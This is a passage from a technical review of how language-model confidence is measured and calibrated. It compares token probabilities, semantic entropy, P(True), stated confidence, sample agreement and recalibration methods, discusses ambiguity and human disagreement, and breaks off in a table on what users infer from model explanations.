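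*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the letter with the highest first-token probability to the written answer in six chat models. On MMLU, a broad set of academic questions, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 model, whose accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer. For Mixtral, the most accurate of the six, they differed on 9.0% of questions, and the two accuracies were almost equal. On opinion questions, a prompt example ending in "Answer: C" led the largest Llama 2 model to give C the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly.

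Newer models can also put very little probability on the answer letters. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) measured the total probability of the four letters under each of four prompts. For instruction-tuned models, the average total was 0.99 with the best prompt and 0.26 with the worst. For reasoning models, it was 0.70 with the best and 0.002 with the worst.

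The usual remedy is to force the model to output a letter and rescale the four letters' probabilities to sum to one. This improved calibration in Müller and colleagues' tests, but it also hides how little probability the model gave to the letters in total. If the letters have a total probability of 0.002 and B has 0.0015 of it, B's rescaled confidence is 0.75. Müller and colleagues therefore chose the prompt with the highest total before forcing the format.

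### One answer, many phrasings

A free-text answer can be worded in many ways, but a token probability measures only how likely the model is to write one exact string. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" answer the same question. These wordings divide the probability between them, so a model that is certain of a fact can give a low probability to every sentence that expresses it.

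The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the strings that mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues do this in three steps: they sample several answers, group them by meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. If c is a group and s an answer in it, then

p(c | x) = Σ_{s in c} p(s | x)

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x)

where x is the question and SE is the semantic entropy. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. The model's confidence in Paris also rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

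Two answers go in the same group if a second model judges that each implies the other, given the question. Kuhn and colleagues used a small classifier trained for this task, and its judgements matched their own labels 92.7% of the time on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Ten answers can require up to 45 comparisons but usually need fewer, because each new answer is compared with only one member of each existing group. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) instead groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning.

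*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task. It predicted errors with a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True). The paper also proposed a version for models that return only text. This version replaces each group's probability, p(c | x), with the share of samples in that group, and it performed about as well.

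Mistakes in grouping answers directly affect the entropy. One model, asked when a television company launched its digital service, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The classifier put these in separate groups, so the entropy was high although the answers agreed. Semantic entropy is even harder to apply to long answers. When Müller and colleagues tried to split scientific answers into separate claims, they often got tens or hundreds of trivial ones, each needing its own check, and they left semantic entropy out of their comparison.

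### P(True): asking whether the answer is right

Kadavath and colleagues avoided the phrasing problem by showing the model its own answer and asking whether it was true or false. The confidence comes from the next token's probabilities:

P(True) = p_T / (p_T + p_F)

where p_T and p_F are the probabilities of "True" and "False". All the phrasings of an answer should get a similar verdict, so none of them is penalized for being only one of many.

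The name refers to several calculations. If "True" has probability 0.72 and "False" has 0.08, the formula above, which *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) also uses, gives 0.9. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses only the probability of the "True" option, 0.72 in this example. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* first adds up the probabilities of each word's variants, such as those with a leading space or capital letters.

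Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was well calibrated for their models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, when the prompt included worked examples, and less so without them. The models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, and showing them several of their other samples before asking them to judge an answer improved the results. This also takes more computation. The version that Farquhar and colleagues tested needs a set of sampled answers and up to 20 labelled examples in the prompt.

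### Verbalized confidence: asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to do this in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, using about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each training label was the model's success rate on that type of problem. They tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. Stated confidence did better than the probability of the answer's tokens, with a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.374. Token probability can be low for a right answer because it is split among all the right answers. On multiplication and division problems with one right answer each, token probability did better, with 0.104 against 0.155.

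In most current work, researchers skip the training and ask the model for a number from 0 to 100, either with the answer or in a follow-up question. This works with any model that returns text and takes little extra computation. Its main weakness is that models use only a few values, mostly high ones, which post-training seems to encourage. Many answers therefore share the same confidence, and no threshold can separate them.

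One way around this is to read the probabilities of the digits the model might have written. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has each digit d from 0 to 9 stand for a range of confidence and averages the midpoints:

confidence = Σ_d P(d) · (d/10 + 0.05)

If the model assigns probability 0.6 to the digit 9 and 0.4 to the digit 7, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87, whereas the written digit alone would give 0.95. This weighted average is finer-grained, but computing it requires token probabilities, not just the model's text.

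A model's stated confidence can also depend only weakly on which answer it is judging. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* gave models either the correct answer to a question or another model's wrong answer. On average, stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for the correct answer, and in 46% of pairs it was the same for both answers.

### Counting samples

Sample agreement needs only text and a rule for matching answers, but it takes the most computation of the four methods. In Müller and colleagues' tests, reasoning models averaged 4,194 tokens per response to a GPQA question, so ten samples take about 42,000 tokens. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) reports clear improvements in calibration with as few as three to five samples.

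Lyu and colleagues also asked whether the top answer's share is the best summary of the samples. They describe two distributions over ten possible answers. In one, the top answer has 50%, the second has 49%, and the other eight divide the remaining 1%. In the other, the top answer again has 50%, but the other nine share the rest equally. The top share is the same in both, while two alternatives tell them apart:

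| Summary | 50/49 split | 50 and the rest spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Top share | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gap between first and second | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Entropy | 0.76 | 1.79 |
| 1 − entropy / log(number of answers) | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The last row converts entropy to a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the answers are more concentrated. The gap and the entropy score rank the two distributions in opposite order. The gap is larger for the second, where no other answer is close to the top one, while the entropy score is higher for the first, where nearly all the probability is on two answers. Only the top share estimates a probability, the chance that the model gives that answer, so there is no particular reason to expect the gap or the entropy score to be calibrated.

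On the four questions in the running example, all three summaries rank the answers in the same order, so AUROC is 0.75 for each. The Brier score is 0.28 for the top share, 0.31 for the entropy score and 0.32 for the gap. In tests on nine sets of reasoning questions with 40 samples each, Lyu and colleagues found that the best summary depended on the model. For GPT-4, the Brier score was 0.114 for the gap, 0.116 for entropy, 0.119 for the top share and 0.181 for a stated percentage. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the top share was the best of the three summaries, with 0.154, and entropy the worst, with 0.182. Length-normalized token probability did much worse than all three, with 0.252.

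### A large comparison on scientific questions

In one of the largest recent comparisons, Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They used seven datasets of science and mathematics questions, with 250 questions from each dataset or subset and usually ten responses to each prompt. They applied four methods to the same responses: P(True), verbalized confidence, sample agreement, and claim-conditioned probability, a token-based method designed to ignore differences in wording.

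Only sample agreement was well calibrated. P(True) and verbalized confidence were close to 1 for most answers from many models, whether or not the answers were right. Claim-conditioned probability multiplies a confidence for every token, so over hundreds of tokens it falls almost to zero.

The main summary figure may make sample agreement look better than it is. It is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, with all bins weighted equally. For multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect. If nine out of ten responses accept an option, those nine have confidence 0.9 and the tenth has 0.1. Exactly one side is right, so accuracy at 0.1 is always one minus accuracy at 0.9. For the same reason, accuracy at 0.5 is always one half. Even if large majorities were no more reliable than small ones, with both right 60% of the time, the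 correlation would be about 0.90.

These yes-or-no judgements make up 595,000 of the 685,000 responses. Sample agreement was also well calibrated on the arithmetic questions, which is better evidence because they don't have this symmetry. The SimpleQA results in the previous section suggest that it may be less well calibrated on obscure facts.

A much smaller test gave a less clear result. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three methods on 50 GPQA questions answered by GPT-4.1 mini. Sample agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for verbalized confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But verbalized confidence was better for choosing which answers to keep, with an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.30 against 0.44 (lower is better). With so few questions, all these differences could be due to chance.

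### Temperature and Platt scaling

A miscalibrated confidence can be corrected afterwards if enough answers have already been marked right or wrong. Temperature scaling chooses the temperature T that gives the best log score on those answers and applies it only to the reported confidence, so the answers don't change. For a single confidence c, it divides the logit, ln(c/(1 − c)), by T. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75.

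Temperature scaling of this kind can't move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other. If answers given 0.9 are right only 30% of the time, no value of T will fix them. Platt scaling adds a shift:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · s + b)))

where s is the original score, often a logit, and a and b are fitted to the marked answers. If a is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change.

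Kadavath and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature was enough to make models trained on human preferences fairly well calibrated on several tests. Müller and colleagues argue that neither correction can help once nearly all confidences have collapsed to the same value. Lowering a constant 0.99 to match average accuracy calibrates the score, but the score still can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The collapse may be incomplete, and small differences between values near 1 can still contain a useful ranking, so AUROC is worth checking before giving up on a score. The correction also has to be fitted with the prompt that will be used, since *Same Answer, Different Confidence* found that a correction fitted with one prompt did not carry over to another.

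### Normalizing against alternative answers

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) proposes another correction, which needs no marked answers. It is based on the observation that a model may accept almost any plausible claim about a subject it has little information on. For example, a model might give 60% confidence to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Both claims can't be true, so a total of 120% is a sign of overconfidence.

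Their method, DINCO (distractor-normalized coherence), has the model generate alternatives to its answer, called distractors, and judge each in a separate prompt. It then divides the answer's confidence by the total:

normalized confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ_c w_c · f(c))

Here f is the model's confidence in a claim, c₀ is its answer, and the sum runs over the distractors. The weight w_c is low for a distractor that repeats another one or doesn't contradict the answer. In the birth-year example, with both weights equal to 1, each year gets a confidence of 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. The maximum prevents the division from raising a confidence. DINCO then averages this figure with sample agreement, using five distractors and five samples in the main tests.

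The weights matter a great deal. Without them, the ECE of the normalized confidence rose from 0.171 to 0.358 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, because the method counted rewordings of the same answer as rivals. The full method compares with the others as follows, with ECE first and AUROC second:

| Method | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.409 / 0.617 |
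| Probability of the answer | 0.149 / 0.819 | 0.263 / 0.800 | 0.098 / 0.773 |
| Sample agreement | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.170 / 0.748 |
| DINCO | 0.097 / 0.879 | 0.089 / 0.786 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

DINCO has the lowest calibration error in all three columns. On TriviaQA, even agreement among 100 samples was worse calibrated than DINCO with a budget of ten. But the plain probability of the answer ranks answers slightly better than DINCO on SimpleQA and needs no extra computation. This is probably because SimpleQA answers are short and usually have one standard form, unlike the long responses in Müller and colleagues' benchmark.

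DINCO isn't always the best choice. On TriviaQA with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, its ECE was 0.177, compared with 0.104 for the probability of the answer. It also works less well without token probabilities. The text-only version for GPT-4.1 had a lower ECE (0.161) than sample agreement, but its AUROC was only 0.605.

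## What does the spread of a model's answers represent?

In the four-question example, the model gives one answer to Q2 six times out of ten and another answer four times. Sample agreement takes the most common answer's share, 0.6, as the model's confidence in that answer. But a 60/40 split can have at least five causes, and each implies a different standard for judging the 0.6.

| Reason for the split | Example | What the 0.6 should match |
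|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of a fact | In what year was this minor politician born? | The chance that the answer is right |
| An ambiguous question | Where is the World Cup going to be? | How often users mean that reading |
| Several acceptable answers | Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. | Nothing in particular |
| Chance described in the prompt | Tommy draws from a bag of 60 red and 40 blue marbles. Which colour does he get? | The stated probability |
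| Disagreement among people | How likely are you to read this book? | The share of people who give that answer |

Only the first question has a single right answer that the model may not know, so the top answer's share is a natural estimate of the chance of being right only for that question. An answer that names either Civil War faction is certain to be correct, and Tommy's imaginary marble has no true colour.

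Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, give a formula that shows why the spread alone can't identify its cause. If q is a question, d one of its possible meanings and a an answer, then

P(a | q) = Σ_d P(d | q) · P(a | d)

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to one meaning of the World Cup question (the host country) and 0.4 to another (the host cities), and can answer both correctly. Its answers split 60/40 even though it isn't missing any facts. A model that interprets the question only as asking for the country, but is uncertain which of two countries is correct, can produce the same split.

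Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty as variability that belongs to the task or data, such as ambiguity or several equally correct phrasings. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls this division too crude for language models. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) explains that it fits badly because aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, but a user can remove ambiguity by clarifying the question, and a choice among several right answers is diversity, not noise. The right response also depends on the cause of the uncertainty. A model that lacks a fact should look it up or abstain, one given an ambiguous question should ask what the user means, and one with several good answers can give one of them.

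### Separating ignorance from ambiguity

*Why Don't You Know?* tests whether existing methods can handle these differences. Its dataset has 539 questions in three versions, all checked by human annotators. One version has a single right answer, another has several, and the third lacks so much context that it can't be answered without clarification. The study applied 16 uncertainty methods to GPT-4.1 and four open models.

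The scores below show how well each method picks out bad answers to discard. A score of 0 means the method does no better than discarding at random, and 1 means it does as well as a perfect ranking. For the ambiguous questions, a request for clarification counts as right and any other answer as wrong.

| Method | Single right answer | Several right answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions mixed |
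|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Averaged over the five models, all 16 methods did worse in both harder settings, but for opposite reasons. When a question has several right answers, the model splits the probability among them, as GPT-3 did when asked to name a prime number. With five equally good answers, each may get a probability of only 0.2, so each looks like a poor guess. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, because the answers mean different things.

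The methods underestimated uncertainty because of ambiguity. The models almost never asked for clarification and usually settled on one reading, which they answered consistently, so their measured uncertainty was lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. An ambiguous question may therefore not produce a 60/40 split, and a narrow spread doesn't show that the question was clear.

The ambiguous questions were more extreme than most, because annotators edited them until no reading was more likely than another. Everyday questions often have a likely reading, and a model that guesses it may serve the user well. Scores fell overall when questions had several right answers, but 4 of the 16 methods scored slightly higher for one model, and 7 did for another. A smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, limited to methods that work from text alone, found the same overall decline.

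*MAQA* (2024), whose dataset supplied these questions, had already found that AUROC fell much further on questions with several right answers than on ambiguous ones. According to *Why Don't You Know?*, *MAQA* also found that the top answer's probability falls as the number of valid answers grows, while the total probability of the valid answers stays about the same. That total would therefore be a better measure of whether the model knows a right answer, but computing it requires a list of the valid answers.

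Detecting ambiguity directly is difficult too. Cole and colleagues tried to use the confidence scores of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, to identify ambiguous questions. Their best method was right 58% of the time on a set where 53% of the questions were ambiguous, so always guessing "ambiguous" would have done nearly as well. They suggest that almost every question is somewhat ambiguous outside its original context.

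Repeated sampling was still useful for predicting errors. Cole and colleagues had the model write out its interpretation before answering, and counted an answer as right if it was right under any accepted reading. On this partly ambiguous set, agreement among ten samples predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.731 for token probability. On clear questions the two were close, at 0.830 for agreement and 0.843 for token probability. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that uncertainty predicts errors better when combined with a separate signal of ambiguity, but its method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear.

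### Chances stated in the prompt

When a prompt describes a random event, the right distribution is known exactly. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models short texts about someone drawing from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and compared the models' next-word probabilities with those implied by the numbers in the text. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure was about 50%.

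The study tested 12 models on marble problems, short stories with the same structure, and draws of a whole number from a stated range. On the marble problems and stories, a simple rule that always gives the more numerous option a 70% probability beat every model. The errors also depended on irrelevant details, such as the order in which the prompt listed the colours. GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the more numerous colour when white was listed first, but when white was listed second, it tended to choose the first colour listed.

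The instruction-tuned models failed at a task they had been given, because Lovering and colleagues told them to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text. Without that instruction, always saying "red" could be considered a sensible prediction, since red is the best single guess.

Across eight pairs of base and tuned models, instruction tuning narrowed the spread of answers, reducing average entropy by 0.50 bits on the marbles, 0.36 on the stories and 1.19 on the number draws. This left roughly half the correct entropy in each case. The base models weren't a good standard either, because on the marble problems they often continued the sentence another way and so put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours. Tuning made the models much more likely to name one of the colours, but they put too much of their probability on a single colour.

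The models may still be able to describe the right distribution. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model the probability that a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its next-token probabilities were far from the stated value. The results were much closer to that value when they asked for the distribution in words or for 30 flips in a row.

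A sequence of coin flips can have the right proportions without being random, because a model writing 30 flips can adjust later flips to balance the earlier ones. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on human preferences avoid repeating an outcome, much as people do when they try to invent a random sequence.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports the same gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it, and proposes to reduce it by having the model accept or reject proposed samples. A simpler solution is to have the model state the distribution and let an ordinary random-number generator draw from it. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, so the size of the errors may have changed. Still, the evidence shows that agreement among samples doesn't always reflect what a model believes. For example, GPT-4o would almost always answer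 "red" to the marble question, but this doesn't mean it would call red almost certain.

### When people disagree

People may disagree about whether a comment is offensive without any of them being wrong. Benchmarks often turn such judgements into a single label by majority vote. Baan and colleagues argued in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) that a model's calibration should not be measured against such a label.

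Suppose that 60 of every 100 annotators call each comment in a set offensive, and models are scored against the majority label. A model that gives "offensive" a probability of 0.6 matches the annotators exactly. But it is scored as correct every time with a confidence of only 0.6, so its ECE is 0.4 and its Brier score is 0.16. A model that gives "offensive" a probability of 1.0 gets a perfect 0 on both, although it implies a consensus that doesn't exist.

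Scoring each comment against one randomly chosen annotator would partly fix this, since a confidence of 0.6 would then be right 60% of the time. But a model could give 0.6 to every comment and look calibrated even if some comments offended far more annotators than others. The cancer test that gave a whole group of patients a 60% risk had the same problem.

A stricter test compares the model's distribution with the human one, comment by comment. Meister and colleagues use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the first example, the model that gives 0.6 has a distance of 0, and the model that gives 1.0 has a distance of 0.4. A single label is still the right standard when people disagree because some of them have a fact wrong. For example, if 40 of 100 people misremember a capital city, a good model shouldn't copy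 their mistake.

Meister and colleagues asked models to simulate how particular groups, such as Democrats or Republicans, would answer survey questions and rate books. GPT-4's average distance from the human answers was 0.550 for its token probabilities, 0.278 for a sequence of 30 simulated answers and 0.229 for a distribution it stated directly. Treating every option as equally likely would have scored 0.363, which is better than the token probabilities but worse than the other two methods. Thirty random draws from the true human distribution would have an average distance of 0.115, so sampling noise may explain some of the gap between the sequence and the stated distribution.

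*BehaviorBench* (2026) also finds, on nine tasks, that most general-purpose models describe human answers more accurately than they simulate them. This gap seems to depend on training, because models trained on data about human behaviour tend to do the reverse. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when researchers sampled its answers and last when they asked it to state the distribution.

### One framework for four kinds of mismatch

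In a November 2026 position paper, Hu and colleagues try to unify these cases by arguing that many failures of language models are forms of miscalibration. They say researchers should always ask which distribution the model produces and which it should match, and they distinguish four facets.

| Facet | What is compared | What it should match | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Sampled outcomes | A distribution requested in the prompt | GPT-4o may choose 7 over 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10 |
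| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | Whether the claim is correct | A model confidently states that "strawberry" has two Rs |
| Distributional | The range of answers | A reference distribution of valid answers | A model recommends historically Black colleges disproportionately to users who seem to be Black |
| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its own competence, or of an action's value | Actual success or usefulness | A model spends nearly 1,000 tokens working out 2 + 3 |

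Hu and colleagues answer the objection that these problems have separate causes and remedies by arguing that the separate remedies are only patches. Retrieving documents can reduce false statements without training the model to recognize what it knows, and raising the temperature can increase variety without training it to recognize which questions deserve varied answers. A system that sends each question to a specialized model would still need a way to judge which model to trust.

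The reply shows that each remedy is incomplete, but it does not show that the four problems are the same problem. The paper formally defines calibration in the usual way, in terms of only confidence and correctness. This definition fits the semantic facet, and it also fits the metacognitive facet when a model states its probability of success.

The probabilistic facet is stricter than calibration because it requires a match on each prompt, not just on average. Suppose a model is given one coin that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time. If it assigns heads a probability of 0.5 for both, it is calibrated over equal numbers of tosses of each coin, but it matches neither coin's distribution.

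The distributional facet depends on which reference distribution is chosen. A model's college recommendations could match where all students enrol, where students similar to the user enrol, or an equal split among suitable colleges. The same model might match one of these distributions but not another, and measurement can't settle which one it should match.

The metacognitive facet also depends on incentives. A model may be rightly certain that 2 + 3 is 5 and still write 1,000 tokens because nothing in its training discouraged long answers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a similar case where a model has low confidence in a diagnosis but gives it anyway because its policy favours responding.

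The framework is therefore most useful for making researchers name the standard they are applying. Hu and colleagues call it diagnostic rather than causal, and accept that no single solution will fix all four facets. But they also describe a model's inability to represent its own uncertainty as the root problem, which is a causal claim and needs more evidence. The *BehaviorBench* results suggest some caution, since models that were good at sampling human answers tended to be worse at describing them.

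### Betting against a stated belief

An accurate belief is of limited use if a model doesn't act on it. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models act on their beliefs, using 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The researchers measured the beliefs of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both by asking for a probability and by reading the token probabilities of "true" and "false". They then showed each model a market price and asked it to bet up to $100 in line with its own estimate.

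If the model's probability of Yes is p and the market's is m, it should bet on Yes when p is greater than m and on No when p is smaller. One of the goals they set the models, maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, also determines the size of the bet. For a bet on Yes, the best fraction of the money to stake is

(p − m) / (1 − m)

With a belief of 0.7 and a market price of 0.454, this is 0.45, or $45 on Yes.

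The models bet on the side their beliefs favoured at most 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin at unfair odds, so the poor results weren't due to an inability to work out a bet. The bets weren't random either, since each model mostly chose the same side whether the goal was to maximize expected money or the expected logarithm of money.

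Seeing the market price might have changed the models' beliefs, but a reasonable change wouldn't reverse a bet. A model that starts at 0.7 and moves part of the way towards the market price of 0.454 should still bet on Yes. More plausibly, the models formed new estimates when they considered the bet, because the betting prompt let them reason first, while the token-probability test required an immediate one-letter answer. Some of the inconsistency may therefore be between two estimates rather than between a belief and an action. That would still be a problem for anyone who uses a model's confidence under one prompt to predict what it will do under another.

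Pal and colleagues also checked whether better-calibrated models bet more consistently, measuring calibration on 127 resolved questions. When beliefs were taken from token probabilities, better-calibrated models bet less consistently, with rank correlations of −0.46 and −0.25 for the two goals. For stated beliefs, the correlations were slightly positive, at 0.25 and 0.11. With only seven models, all four correlations could easily be due to chance. The results give no good reason to expect a model that is well calibrated on static questions to bet in line with its beliefs.

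## Can users, probes or the model itself read the answer distribution?

Sampling a model dozens of times reveals its answer distribution, but most users ask once and judge the answer by its wording, including any doubts the model expresses. That works only if the wording reflects the distribution and people interpret it correctly. Researchers have tested both conditions, and have also tried to recover the answer directly from the numbers the model computes internally.

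### Asking the model to describe its own answers

A percentage attached to one answer leaves out the rest of the distribution. On Q3 in the four-question example, the model could reply "B, 90% sure", which describes its top answer accurately. If it replied "probably B, but with a 10% chance of C", it would describe the whole distribution, and the user would also see the right answer, C.

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, developed a way to score such summaries. Let A be a set of sampled answers, S a summary of them, and B one more answer from the same model. The summary is ideal if

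I(A; B) = I(S; B)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who has only an ideal summary can predict the model's next answer as well as someone who has all the samples. A summary falls short if it omits an answer, adds one that the model wouldn't give, or gets the proportions wrong.

Nobody can calculate this directly for free text, so Kirchhof and colleagues use missing words. They prove that, under mild conditions, a summary is ideal exactly when it leads to the same predictions for every missing word as the samples do. The test has four steps:

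1. Sample 50 answers to a question, and obtain the summary to be scored.
2. Sample another answer and hide one of its words.
3. Ask a second model, the judge, to fill the gap, once with the summary in its prompt and once with the 50 samples.
4. Measure the distance between the judge's two sets of word probabilities.

The final score averages the distance over many words, 50 new answers per question and 1,000 questions per dataset, so lower is better. In one illustration, the hidden word is the surname of Australia's first prime minister, Edmund Barton. The judge assigns probabilities of 0.70 to "Barton" and 0.28 to "Deakin" with the summary, compared with 0.78 and 0.18 with the samples. About 0.10 of the probability would have to move between words to make the two predictions equal.

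To check the metric, Kirchhof and colleagues had a model write summaries of known quality for 3,000 questions. SelfReflect ranked good summaries above bad ones in 98.8% of pairs, and a model asked to rate the summaries did so in 98.3%. Other pairs compared a good summary with an almost-good one, which contained nothing false but left out some answers and details. SelfReflect ranked the good summary higher in 93.2% of these pairs, but the model's ratings did so in only 47.3%, about the same as guessing. When the alternative was the most common answer alone, SelfReflect ranked the summary that also described the uncertainty higher in 85% of pairs, and the model's ratings did so in only 19%.

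SelfReflect also agreed with the majority of five human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.69 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). It is noisier on single questions. In multiple-choice tests, where the true distance is easy to calculate, its per-question rank correlation with that distance was 0.65, compared with 0.76 for the model's ratings. Both ranked the summary types perfectly when averaged over the whole dataset.

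Kirchhof and colleagues then scored 20 open models on questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table gives some of the scores, multiplied by 1,000. The first column is a baseline in which the model gives only its ordinary answer, choosing the most likely token at each step.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Asked to list possibilities | Reasons, then lists them | Summarizes 20 of its samples |
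|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 96 | – | 105 | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning model) | 103 | – | 104 | 89 |

Without samples, the models' summaries were usually less faithful than the ordinary answer, and reasoning tended to make them worse. A few small models improved on the ordinary answer by one or two points. When given their own samples, nearly all the models wrote better summaries, and on one subset Qwen2.5 72B scored 88, close to the 90 scored by people summarizing the same samples. The models can therefore describe their answer distribution when given samples from it, but have difficulty accessing it without them. Generating 20 samples and a summary took 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer.

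The gaps in the table look small partly because the baseline is strong. On half the questions, Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time, so its ordinary answer was already the best possible summary. Its reasoned summaries still mentioned several answers on 67% of these questions, compared with 85% of the questions where the samples differed. Kirchhof and colleagues call the summaries nearly independent of the distribution. These percentages suggest a link, but it is far too weak for a user to rely on.

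Training didn't solve the problem either. Kirchhof and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 good summaries, but it improved only on the questions it had been trained on. It apparently memorized individual summaries without learning a general way to describe its own distribution.

A summary can get a good SelfReflect score without being useful or true. One that simply pasted all 50 samples together would probably score very well, so Kirchhof and colleagues recommend reporting the summary's length too. A faithful summary also repeats the false answers the model tends to give, and it doesn't show whether a split between answers comes from ignorance, ambiguity or something else.

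### Evidence that models can predict themselves

Other experiments are more favourable to the models. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour without writing out any reasoning. In one task, a model predicted which word would appear at a given position in its reply. In another, it predicted which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning. On average across the tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2's predictions for the dilemmas were also much closer than its immediate choices to the choices it made after reasoning.

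This is compatible with the SelfReflect results because Naphade and colleagues set easier tasks. They asked about one word or one choice between two options, whereas SelfReflect requires every plausible answer and its likelihood. Even for the dilemmas, no single reply described the distribution. The researchers averaged ten runs of the prediction, so they still relied on sampling. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier results of this kind and accepts that models have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but adds that accurate self-prediction does not demonstrate explicit awareness of their own processing.

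Models often fail to report even one number from their distribution accurately. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that, on MMLU-Pro, the average stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was 25 to 60 percentage points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities. It was also 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, which was 16% to 29%. The worst cases were questions where the token probabilities were widely spread but the model still gave a high number.

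Models may express uncertainty better in words than in numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave a model scenarios that called for uncertainty and recorded how often it wrongly expressed certainty. The model made this error in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to choose a number, usually the top of the scale. Users who ask for a number because they want precision may therefore get a more overconfident answer.

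### What users infer from the wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured what users learn from a model's explanations. In the study, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers took from the probability of the option letter for multiple-choice questions and from P(True) for trivia.

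In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that the models wrote by default. Their estimates barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal confidence did so fairly well:

| Model | AUROC of model's confidence | AUROC of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
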